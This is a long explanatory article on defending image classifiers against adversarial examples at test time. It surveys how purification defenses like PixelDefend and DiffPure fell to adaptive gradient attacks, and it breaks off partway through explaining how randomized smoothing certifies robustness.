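# Certified test-time defenses and why they survived adaptive attacks

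## What does a certificate promise that a robustness test does not?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The familiar examples are pictures. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) shows a photograph of a panda that a classifier mistakes for a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. It also shows a stop sign with a few stickers, which people can still read easily but deep-learning models can misread.

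Many defenses against such inputs change how developers train the model. A test-time defense acts when the trained model receives an input. It may clean the input, adjust the model, or take a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Most test-time defenses had only experimental evidence to support them, and attackers later broke most of those. A smaller group comes with a certificate, a proof that the model's answer stays the same for every change to the input within a stated limit. The guarantees of randomized smoothing, the best-known certified method, still hold.

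### How big is a small change?

A proof about every small change to an image needs a definition of "small". A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which researchers usually put on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation is the list of amounts by which the attacker shifts those numbers. Its l-infinity size is the largest single shift. Its l2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

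In a toy image of four grey pixels, an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.1 makes a change of size 0.1 in l-infinity and 0.2 in l2, since the square root of 4 × 0.01 is 0.2. An attacker who shifts only one pixel, by 0.2, makes a change of size 0.2 in both. A limit of 0.2 in l2 therefore allows both attacks, while a limit of 0.1 in l-infinity allows only the first.

The two measures differ much more on real images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that an l2 change of size 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file, ten pixels by 80 steps, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. A standard picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, holds 150,528 numbers. Spread evenly over all of them, the same l2 change comes to about two thirds of a step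 each. A guarantee for l2 changes up to 1.0 therefore covers all l-infinity changes only up to about two thirds of a step, while researchers commonly test ImageNet models against l-infinity changes of four steps.

### What the attacker may do, and what the attacker knows

A limit on the size of the change is one part of a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defense to state the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or one in particular), the changes the attacker may make, and the attacker's knowledge. They argue that without these, no experiment could contradict the claim of robustness. An attack must also stay within the threat model to break the defense. If a team claims robustness to l2 changes up to 1.5, an attack that uses another kind of change may be well worth knowing about, but it does not contradict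 that claim.

The usual size limits represent real attackers poorly. For example, stickers on a stop sign are a huge change by the l-infinity measure. Carlini and colleagues argue that the limits are still useful because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although withstanding those changes guarantees nothing about others.

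They assume the attacker knows how the defense works, and they allow only something easy to replace, like a cryptographic key, to stay secret. Random numbers drawn anew for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed secret vector added to the model's outputs does not qualify, because an attacker could work it out by comparing the outputs with what the model should return.

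An adaptive attack uses this knowledge. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it as an attack constructed after the defense is fully specified and restricted only by the threat model. Adaptive attacks are needed because most ordinary attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the model's error fastest. A defense can make the gradient useless to the attack without removing any adversarial examples. Measured robustness then rises, but a different search can still find the inputs that fool the model. An attempt at an adaptive attack can also fail. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defenses whose own evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks.

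### Purify, optimize or vote

Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before the input reaches the model. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists PixelDefend, which uses a generative model (one trained to produce realistic images), and a later method built on diffusion models. One assumption behind such work is that adversarial examples lie mostly where training data are sparse, so moving them back towards typical images should undo the attack.

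Other defenses solve a new optimization problem for each input. The "anti-adversary" method, which *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) uses as a comparison, adds a perturbation chosen to reinforce the model's initial prediction, the opposite of what an attacker does. Some methods adjust the model instead of the input. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) reports that such defenses require at least twice as much computation as the underlying model, and sometimes 500 times as much. These defenses overlap with purification, since some purifiers clean an image by running an optimization, and *Robust Feature Inference* groups both under one name.

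Randomized voting runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Randomized smoothing does this using random noise. But voting over noise is not in itself a certificate. Cohen and colleagues point to earlier work that proposed much the same procedure as a heuristic and proved nothing about it. The certificates came later, when researchers proved theorems about the vote.

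All of these designs are hard to test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of robust image classifiers but excluded models that have zero gradients, have random components or run an optimization loop on each input. These exclusions cover many of the test-time defenses just described. The paper's reasons were that these features often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test had proved reliable across them. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for these defenses than for other classifiers.

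### One classifier, two numbers

The goal is to know a classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a classifier f to be robust on an image x with correct label y and a size limit ε, f(x′) must equal y for every x′ within distance ε of x. A single counterexample disproves this, but repeatedly failing to find one doesn't prove it, because the set of possible x′ is vast.

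An attack is a search for that counterexample. If the search succeeds, the image is not robust. If it fails, the image may be robust or the search may have been poor. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after every attack so far, is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A certificate covers every allowed change, including those no attacker has thought of, so the share of images both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound.

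Suppose a team tests a classifier on 1,000 images and reports 70% empirical robust accuracy and 45% certified accuracy, for the same kind and size of change. The images fall into groups:

| Images | What the team knows |
|---|---|
| 300 | Not robust: the classifier gets them wrong, either unaltered or after an attack |
| 450 | Robust: a proof covers every allowed change |
| 250 | Unsettled: no attack has worked and no proof exists |

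The true robust accuracy on these images is between 45% and 70%. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, perhaps by a lot, and a tighter proof can raise the lower bound, but neither can move its bound outside this range. We can't tell from the two bounds where in the range the true accuracy lies. A low certified accuracy is not in itself a sign of weakness, because the 250 unsettled images may all be robust.

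An attack result and a certificate bracket the true robust accuracy only if they cover the same kind of input change and the same model. An attack result for l-infinity changes and a certificate for l2 changes do not form a bracket. Neither do results for a bare model and for the same model with a defense wrapped around it, so if the certificate applies to the vote, the attack has to target the vote.

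Croce and colleagues report only attack results because certified figures are often far below a model's true robustness, while good attacks usually give a closer estimate. That seems right for the conventional models they admit to the ranking, where standard attacks work well. The argument is much weaker for a defense that confuses the attack, because the measured figure can then be off by almost any amount.

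More testing does not by itself provide the guarantee that a certificate does. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random and needs to find the fault only once.

### Exact, conservative and high-probability proofs

An exact (or complete) method determines whether any allowed change within a given limit alters the answer for a given input. A conservative method either proves that no such change exists or returns no verdict, which can happen even when the input is robust. A high-probability certificate relies on random sampling and has a small error probability fixed in advance, for instance 0.1%. This is the chance that unlucky sampling by the defender produces a wrong certificate, not the share of attacks that succeed.

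*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of why conservative methods fail to prove some true properties. Two inputs, p and q, each range from −1 to 1. One layer computes p + q and p − q, and the next adds the two results, so the output is 2p and stays between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each intermediate value finds that p + q and p − q each lie between −2 and 2. Because it ignores how they depend on each other, it bounds the output between −4 and 4. If safety required an output below 3, the network would be safe, but this method could not prove it. These overestimates accumulate over many layers.

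Exact methods can recover the loss by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and in practice the methods run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, under l-infinity changes of two brightness steps. With 1,000 seconds per image, a leading verifier proved that the classifier was correct and robust on 60.28% of 10,000 test images, and timed out on 14.33%. As in the invented example, the true figure is known only to lie within a range, here about 60.3% to 74.6%, because the exact method did not finish.

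### How far do proofs from the weights reach now?

Most exact and conservative methods work from the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, and for years this limited them to small networks. When Cohen and colleagues published their smoothing theorem in 2019, exact methods had reached only networks with about 100,000 activations (the values a network computes in its inner layers), and no conservative method had worked on a network capable of handling ImageNet. Smoothing had worked on one because its proof needs only the network's answers to noisy inputs and assumes nothing about its internals. *SoK*, a 2020 survey by Li, Xie and Li, also reports that the deterministic methods get no further than a reduced version of ImageNet and that only smoothing handles the full one.

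That is no longer entirely true, though progress has been uneven. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report included an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, on tasks that ranged from altering a single pixel to altering all of them. Its vision transformers, small relatives of the architecture behind language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had cut down the layers to make verification feasible. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights of wide networks across two graphics processors and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds, but in exact verification other data took up most of the memory.

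The largest jump has come from networks built to be easy to certify. If no change to the input can move the output by more than K times the size of that change, then an output that is a margin m away from flipping cannot flip for any change smaller than m/K. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed every layer so that K is at most 1, and trained such networks with up to two billion parameters. One of them reached 57.0% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 41.2% certified accuracy at an l2 size of 36/255 (about 0.14). These certificates have no probability of error.

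Network size therefore no longer rules out deterministic certificates. However, for l2 perturbations of size 1.0, the two-billion-parameter design certifies 22.4%, while Cohen and colleagues certified about 37% by smoothing in 2019. The design also offers little to someone who already has an ordinary trained network. The bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, and without special construction that product can be so large that the certified radius is nearly zero.

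## Why did purification defenses fall to adaptive attacks?

Purification started from the unproven intuition that moving an attacked image back towards typical ones undoes the attack. Two versions from 2018, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, looked strong in their designers' own tests. How they failed explains much of what happened to later purifiers.

### How PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean an image

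PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that gives an image a probability by predicting each pixel from the pixels before it. The defense looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. It can't compare all the candidates, so it picks the most probable allowed value for each pixel in turn. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. Given an input x, the defense searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. If the generator can produce only clean-looking images, this replacement should remove the attacker's changes.

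Gradient attacks seemed to fail here because the gradient has to pass through the purifier. Both purifiers repeat a calculation many times, feeding each output into the next. This makes them equivalent to an extremely deep network, whose gradient is the product of the slopes of all the steps. Over 100 steps, a signal that shrinks by 10% at each step falls to less than 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% at each step becomes almost 14,000 times larger. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole system for this reason, and because of the computation it would take. It claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for l-infinity changes of 0.031, about eight brightness steps, with a classifier that had no other protection.

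### Two ways around a useless gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past PixelDefend without computing the purifier's gradient. A purifier g is supposed to leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x and its slope is roughly 1. Their attack runs the input through the real purifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the original input, treating the purifier's slope as exactly 1. They call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

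Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the measured slope is zero and an ordinary attack can't tell which way to change the pixel. BPDA instead uses the classifier's slope at 0.4. If the classifier's error rises with brightness there, the attack brightens the pixel slightly and repeats until the pixel passes 0.45 and the defense rounds it to 0.5. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. It also has to keep the real purifier in the forward calculation. When the approximation was used in both the forward and backward calculations against PixelDefend, the attack did not work at all.

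BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

Randomness causes a different problem. One defense rescaled each image to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. A change that fools the classifier at one size may do nothing at another, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, runs the defense many times, averages the gradients, and changes the image in the direction that works on average. This is mathematically valid because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The defense's designers had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. EOT reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from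 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only when the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

Defense-GAN held up better because its purifier worked less well than its designers intended. A perfect purifier would leave any image that the generator can produce unchanged, so an attacker could search the generator's outputs for one that looks like x but gets a different label. Such images exist, so a perfect Defense-GAN would have had 0% robust accuracy in this test, which used handwritten digits. The real defense finds z by an imperfect search, which alters those images. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time, which left the defense with 55% robust accuracy.

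### Six broken, one weakened, and no certificates tested

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge. Their attacks completely broke six of the seven that relied on unusable gradients and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

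Thermometer encoding, one of the six, shows how a weak attack can spoil training as well as testing. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on ten levels becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers trained a model against an attack they had built for this encoding, and reported 80% robust accuracy at 0.031. Because the model had learned to resist a weak attack, BPDA cut its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding.

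*Obfuscated Gradients* explicitly leaves out two defenses from the same conference that came with proofs, and a third that was claimed to be robust only against attackers without access to the model. Its count therefore covers only defenses supported by tests alone, and it can't show that certificates survive adaptive attacks because the study didn't attack any certified defenses.

### What does optimizing for each input add?

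Four years later, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, repeated the exercise on nine newer defenses that run an iterative calculation for every input. Most alter the image, and others alter the model or its inner values. The attacker knew everything except the state of the random-number generator. The team tailored an attack to each defense and also attacked the static model, which is the same classifier without the test-time step. This comparison matters because adversarial training had already made many of the classifiers robust before the defense was added.

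The table below shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). The last column gives running time as a multiple of the static model's.

| Defense | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Static model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control: corrects the network's inner values | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
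| HD: pushes the image away from all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary: reinforces the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purifier: makes altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purifier trained together with the classifier | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier: makes the image look unaltered to a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
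| Contrastive purifier: restores structure typical of natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP: adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Croce and colleagues measured the claimed figure for closed-loop control by repeating the original attack. The defense's own paper reported about 50%.

All nine papers had overestimated the robustness of their defenses. The team concluded that none of them significantly improved on static defenses, and that four made a robust classifier weaker. For three of those four, the loss is 2 percentage points or less, mostly on samples of 1,000 images, so "no better" seems a safer reading than "worse". The main exception is ADP, which raised a classifier from no robustness to 33.7%. But the adversarially trained models in the same table reach 50% to 67% without the extra computation.

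The anti-adversary defense could not have worked in principle, because it only reinforces the model's first prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. This reinforcement makes the confidence score high almost everywhere, which leaves gradient attacks with no useful gradient to follow. An attack that uses only the final label avoids this problem, and it reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defense.

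A default in AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, inflated several of the claims. SODEF and the contrastive purifier were both tested by attacking the static model with AutoAttack and then running the resulting images through the defense. AutoAttack returns the original image when its attacks fail or when the classifier already gets the image wrong. The static models were fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. SODEF's accuracy on this test was 60.9%. It fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues also kept the altered images from failed attacks.

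The self-supervised purifier tries eleven correction sizes, with five steps for each. BPDA treats that whole process as if it left the image unchanged, so the attack needed a better approximation. The team averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images to push every stage towards a wrong label. This reduced the defense's accuracy under attack to 3.7%.

### DiffPure adds noise and takes it away

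By 2022, purification defenses could use a stronger generative model, the diffusion model. It learns to remove noise from images and can create new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to turn it back into a clean-looking image. The added noise should mask the attack while preserving the picture's main content.

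An attacked image x_a becomes √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is random Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. With α = 0.9, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast, and each pixel value receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, several times the largest change an attacker can make to it within a limit of 8/255. The denoising steps then start from this noisy image. The noise must be strong enough to mask the attack without destroying the information needed to classify the image.

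Nie and colleagues proved two theorems, which they used to explain how much noise to add. The first shows that as noise increases, the distributions of clean and attacked images get steadily closer, as measured by KL divergence. This makes the method plausible, but the result is about whole populations of images, and an attacker needs only one image whose label changes. It also describes the images before denoising, and puts no limit on what the denoiser does next.

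The second theorem concerns single images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the l2 distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most

‖attack‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C + (a term for the denoiser's output),

where C depends on the number of values in the image and on δ. (Nie and colleagues write the middle factor in another form, which is equal to this one.) The bound can't be smaller than the attack itself, so it never promises that purification brings the image closer to the original. It is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image, which holds 3,072 numbers, with α = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the middle term alone comes to about 27. An l-infinity attack of 8/255 has an l2 size of at most 1.7, or 3.5 if pixel values run from −1 to 1.

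Even a tight bound on distance would not guarantee the correct label, because adversarial examples are by definition close to images that the classifier labels correctly. Neither theorem involves the classifier, so neither can certify its predictions.

The evidence for DiffPure's robustness therefore came from tests, which were more careful than most. Nie and colleagues recognized that they needed gradients through the whole purifier, and they averaged 20 random runs at each step of the attack. On CIFAR-10, they reported 70.64% robust accuracy for l-infinity changes of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable adversarially trained model without extra training data. For l2 changes of 0.5, they reported 78.58%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy for l-infinity changes of 4/255 ranged from 40.93% to 44.39%, depending on the classifier.

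### What the first tests of DiffPure got wrong

The first problem found was with the gradient. Computing it directly means storing the intermediate values of every denoising step, which took more memory than the hardware had. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the final image. This method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

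Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint gradient, which is exact in theory, with an approximate one that could be computed reliably. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or in many small ones, so they built a version of the purifier with few enough steps to differentiate directly and used its gradient to attack the full one. With this gradient, the same repeated-step attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% using adjoint gradients.

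The choice of attack mattered too. In these tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, still the usual benchmark, almost 17 points more than under a plain gradient attack with averaging. GDMP, a related purifier that uses the input image to guide the denoising, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. DISCO, which uses no diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero.

BPDA succeeded against PixelDefend but did badly on GDMP. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. BPDA treats the purifier as if it did nothing, which is nearly right for blurring or JPEG compression because they leave a clean image almost unchanged. Diffusion purifiers such as GDMP make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation points the attack in poor directions.

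Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, got around the memory limit by storing only the image at each step. On the backward pass, their attack rebuilds one step at a time, passes the gradient through, and discards the rest. Memory use stays almost constant, even for 1,000 steps. They also added a second objective that pushes the denoised image away from the noisy one at many intermediate stages, so that not all of the signal has to pass through the whole chain. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88%, very close to what Lee and Kim had found with a different method. *ADBM* (2024), which introduces a competing diffusion purifier, still judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and called for full gradients with more averaging and more attack steps.

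Most tests also made the mistake of purifying the final attacked image only once. DiffPure is random, so the same attacked image may be labeled correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Suppose an image fools the system in 30% of runs. A single run has a 70% chance of counting it as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues found that 46.3% of attacked images gave DiffPure mixed results. Scoring a single run overstated robustness against ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points.

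Wang and colleagues also found a weakness in gradient averaging (EOT), which relies on most random runs sharing a vulnerability. If two groups of runs are fooled by very different changes to the image, the averaged gradient can point toward a change that fools neither group. Their attack targets the runs that share a vulnerability.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argued that the gradients still contained errors even after this work. Because of rounding, software that rebuilt the denoising steps one at a time used slightly different time points on the backward pass. Some attacks averaged too few runs. For purifiers such as GDMP, the software also ignored one path by which the input affects the output. The researchers fixed these problems and ran a standard attack. Under the old single-run scoring, DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an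 earlier study. On CIFAR-10 with ten runs per image, its accuracy was 17.19% if any wrong answer counted as a failure, and 39.45% if the majority label decided.

Specialized additions to the attack helped little once the gradients were correct. DiffAttack's extra objective gave the same majority-vote result on CIFAR-10, and on one ImageNet classifier it weakened the attack, leaving 42.21% accuracy compared with 32.81% under the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues explain theoretically why the standard attack is enough. The denoiser is a neural network, and an accurate gradient steers it into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem covers what the attack optimizes but not how often it succeeds, which has to be judged from the measured accuracies.

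### How much robustness was left?

The table collects the results for DiffPure.

| Test of DiffPure | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, original claim | 70.64% | 78.58% | 44.39% |
| Lee and Kim, direct gradients through a shorter purifier | 46.84% | 79.45% | – |
| Kang and colleagues, full gradients | 46.88% | 64.06% | 31.25% |
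| Kassis and colleagues, majority of several runs | 39.45% | – | 29.69% |
| Kassis and colleagues, any wrong run counts | 17.19% | – | 12.11% |

The CIFAR-10 figures from Kassis and colleagues are for a larger classifier, for which the original claim was 71.29%. They tested 256 images from each dataset, with ten runs per image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, so a difference of a point or two means little.

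Better gradients roughly account for the fall from about 70% to just under 50%, and the rest depends on the scoring rule. The harshest rule suits a login page, where an attacker can keep trying and needs to get in only once, but it also penalizes unreliability that has nothing to do with an attack. When Wang and colleagues applied the same ten-run rule to unattacked images, DiffPure's accuracy dropped from 90.98% to 76.56%. Majority voting is more lenient and arguably fairer, but it multiplies the computation for a defense that its designers already considered too slow for real-time use. It also carries no formal guarantee.

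None of these norm-limited attacks reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to zero. The remaining 39% is a substantial effect, because the classifier had no other protection and would have had almost no robust accuracy alone. For l2 changes of 0.5, 64% remained. The evidence no longer supports the claim that DiffPure beats adversarial training, since the adversarially trained models in the original comparison scored 65.24% and 78.32% in the same two CIFAR-10 settings. Each of DiffPure's remaining figures is also only an upper bound, which has already dropped several times.

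### Does the purifier remove the attack?

Some of the remaining robustness seems to have little to do with cleaning the image, as the original DiffPure paper hinted. Nie and colleagues also tested a version that added no fresh randomness while denoising. It was slightly more accurate on clean images, but its robust accuracy was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the standard version. They suggested that the lack of randomness made it more vulnerable.

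*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this by giving the attacker the random numbers as well. It concludes that these defenses rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and cannot remove the attacker's changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reaches a similar view after comparing how purifiers respond to small changes across an image. The purifiers often weakened a change by smoothing or redirecting it, but seldom restored the original response. Hiding the direction of attack therefore helps only until an attacker finds a change that works across most of the random runs.

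Kassis and colleagues looked for a change to the image that would survive purification. Ordinary attacks shift each pixel separately, and the purifier's noise hides many of those shifts. Their low-frequency attack alters neighbouring pixels together, so the change is smooth and survives the noise. The attack must keep a learned measure of how different two images look to people under a fixed threshold, but it has no norm limit. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 against a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and to 0% on ImageNet against votes over fewer copies.

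The attack doesn't stay within the 8/255 limit, so this doesn't contradict the claims about changes within it. It does bear on the broader claim by Nie and colleagues that DiffPure defends against unseen kinds of attack. They reported 55.0% accuracy against one such attack, which slightly warps the image. Kassis and colleagues didn't attack the certified diffusion-based procedures, whose guarantees cover only small l2 changes.

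### Have newer defenses done better?

MimicDiffusion goes further than DiffPure by generating a new image from pure noise and using the input only as a guide. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%, but the original attack had no meaningful gradient to use. The input affects the output only through the guidance, and standard software doesn't compute gradients through that step unless someone enables it. With those gradients included, Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 25.78% by majority vote for l-infinity changes of 8/255, and 2.73% if a single wrong answer in 128 runs counted as a failure.

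"Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 defense, makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and feeds them to the network together, rather than trying to clean the image. It then takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network and combines them by adjusting the scores and keeping, for each class, the third-highest score across the layers. The defense attracted some hope because, when researchers started from a blank image and optimized it for "cat", the result had cat-like features, which earlier researchers had seen in models that truly were robust.

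Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the gradients were still misleading. They first checked the original attack on a modified classifier in which every input had an adversarial example nearby, and it found only 60% of them. Then they replaced the unusual scoring rule with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and tried the resulting images on the real defense. With averaging over randomness and more steps, this reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, for l-infinity changes of 8/255. These figures come from 100 test images and the released version of the defense, which had no adversarial training.

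A published break needs checking just as a published defense does, because attackers can make mistakes too. The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug that let the changes to the images grow to ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found it. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

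The attack needed no new ideas. Breaking a purification defense now mostly requires applying known methods patiently, which puts a heavy burden on anyone who proposes a new defense.

*TARO* (2026) describes a newer purifier that also relies on diffusion models. In its tests on CIFAR-10, the low-frequency attack reduced accuracy with two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%, while the new purifier remained substantially more robust. It also withstood images the attack had generated against one of the standard purifiers. Like DiffPure's first results, these come from the defense's own designers.

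## How does randomized smoothing prove that no small perturbation works?

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, has an ordinary network, the base classifier f, vote on each copy, and returns the most common label. This is cruder than DiffPure, which uses a network to remove the noise it adds, but an attacker can influence the vote only by shifting every noisy copy by the same amount. The proof works because the effect of such a shift on Gaussian noise is easy to calculate exactly.

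The smoothed classifier g has a short definition:

g(x) = the class that f(x + ε) is most likely to return

Here ε is Gaussian noise, with an independent random number for each value in the image. These numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which is the same for every image. A is the most likely class, p_A is its probability, and p_B is the probability of the second most likely class.

An attacker who changes x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Only the noise along the direction of δ helps hide this shift, and its standard deviation is just σ, so certified radii are one to four times σ rather than hundreds of times σ. Cohen and colleagues suggest picturing the large random noise as drowning out the small attack. On an ImageNet picture with σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has an l2 length of about 194, while the changes that smoothing certifies at that noise level are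 shorter than 2. This comparison overstates how much the noise hides, because nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to δ.

### The first guarantees came from privacy research

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, proved the first guarantee for this kind of procedure. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a database without exposing anyone's record. It requires a randomized computation whose outcomes have nearly the same probabilities when one record changes:

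P(outcome from x) ≤ e^β · P(outcome from x′) + γ

The numbers β and γ set how strict the requirement is. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise, the inequality holds for every x′ within a chosen distance of x.

Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, allows γ = 0. Suppose that β = 0.5, so that no probability can change by more than a factor of about 1.65, and that f returns A for 80% of the noisy copies and B for 20%. An attack can cut A's share to 48.5% at worst and raise B's to 33% at most, so A still wins. The general condition is

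p_A > e^(2β) · p_B + (1 + e^β) · γ

The inequality holds whatever a network does with the noisy image, so the network's size and design don't matter. Lecuyer and colleagues used this to certify predictions on ImageNet by placing a small noisy network in front of a large one that someone else had already trained.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) got larger radii by using Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. To change the winning class, an attacker has to shift the distribution of f's answers by a minimum divergence, which depends on p_A and p_B. But applying f can't make the two clouds of noisy images easier to tell apart than they already are. The divergence between the answers is therefore at most the divergence between the clouds, which is a·‖δ‖²/(2σ²) for a measure of order a. If that is below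 the minimum, the winning class stays the same.

Both guarantees are valid, but they certify smaller radii than they could. The privacy inequality limits the change in a vote share with a straight line, while the true limit is a curve. The divergence argument allows for vote changes that no classifier could produce when the Gaussian is shifted. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Lecuyer and colleagues' formula certifies a radius of about 0.28, and Li and colleagues' formula certifies about 0.95.

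Cohen and colleagues found the exact limit in 2019. Their theorem guarantees that g(x + δ) = A for every δ with an l2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ(z) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Half of the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. Similarly, 99% lies below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. In the example, R is about 1.16.

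### Finding the worst possible classifier

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. The defender knows only that f returns A for at least a fraction p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who perturbs x by δ shifts all the noisy copies by δ. The answer stays A if f still returns A for more than half of the shifted copies.

Many classifiers would give A the share p at x, and the defender can't tell which of them f is. So Cohen and colleagues look for the one that gives A the smallest share after the shift. If that classifier still gives A more than half of its votes, all the others do too.

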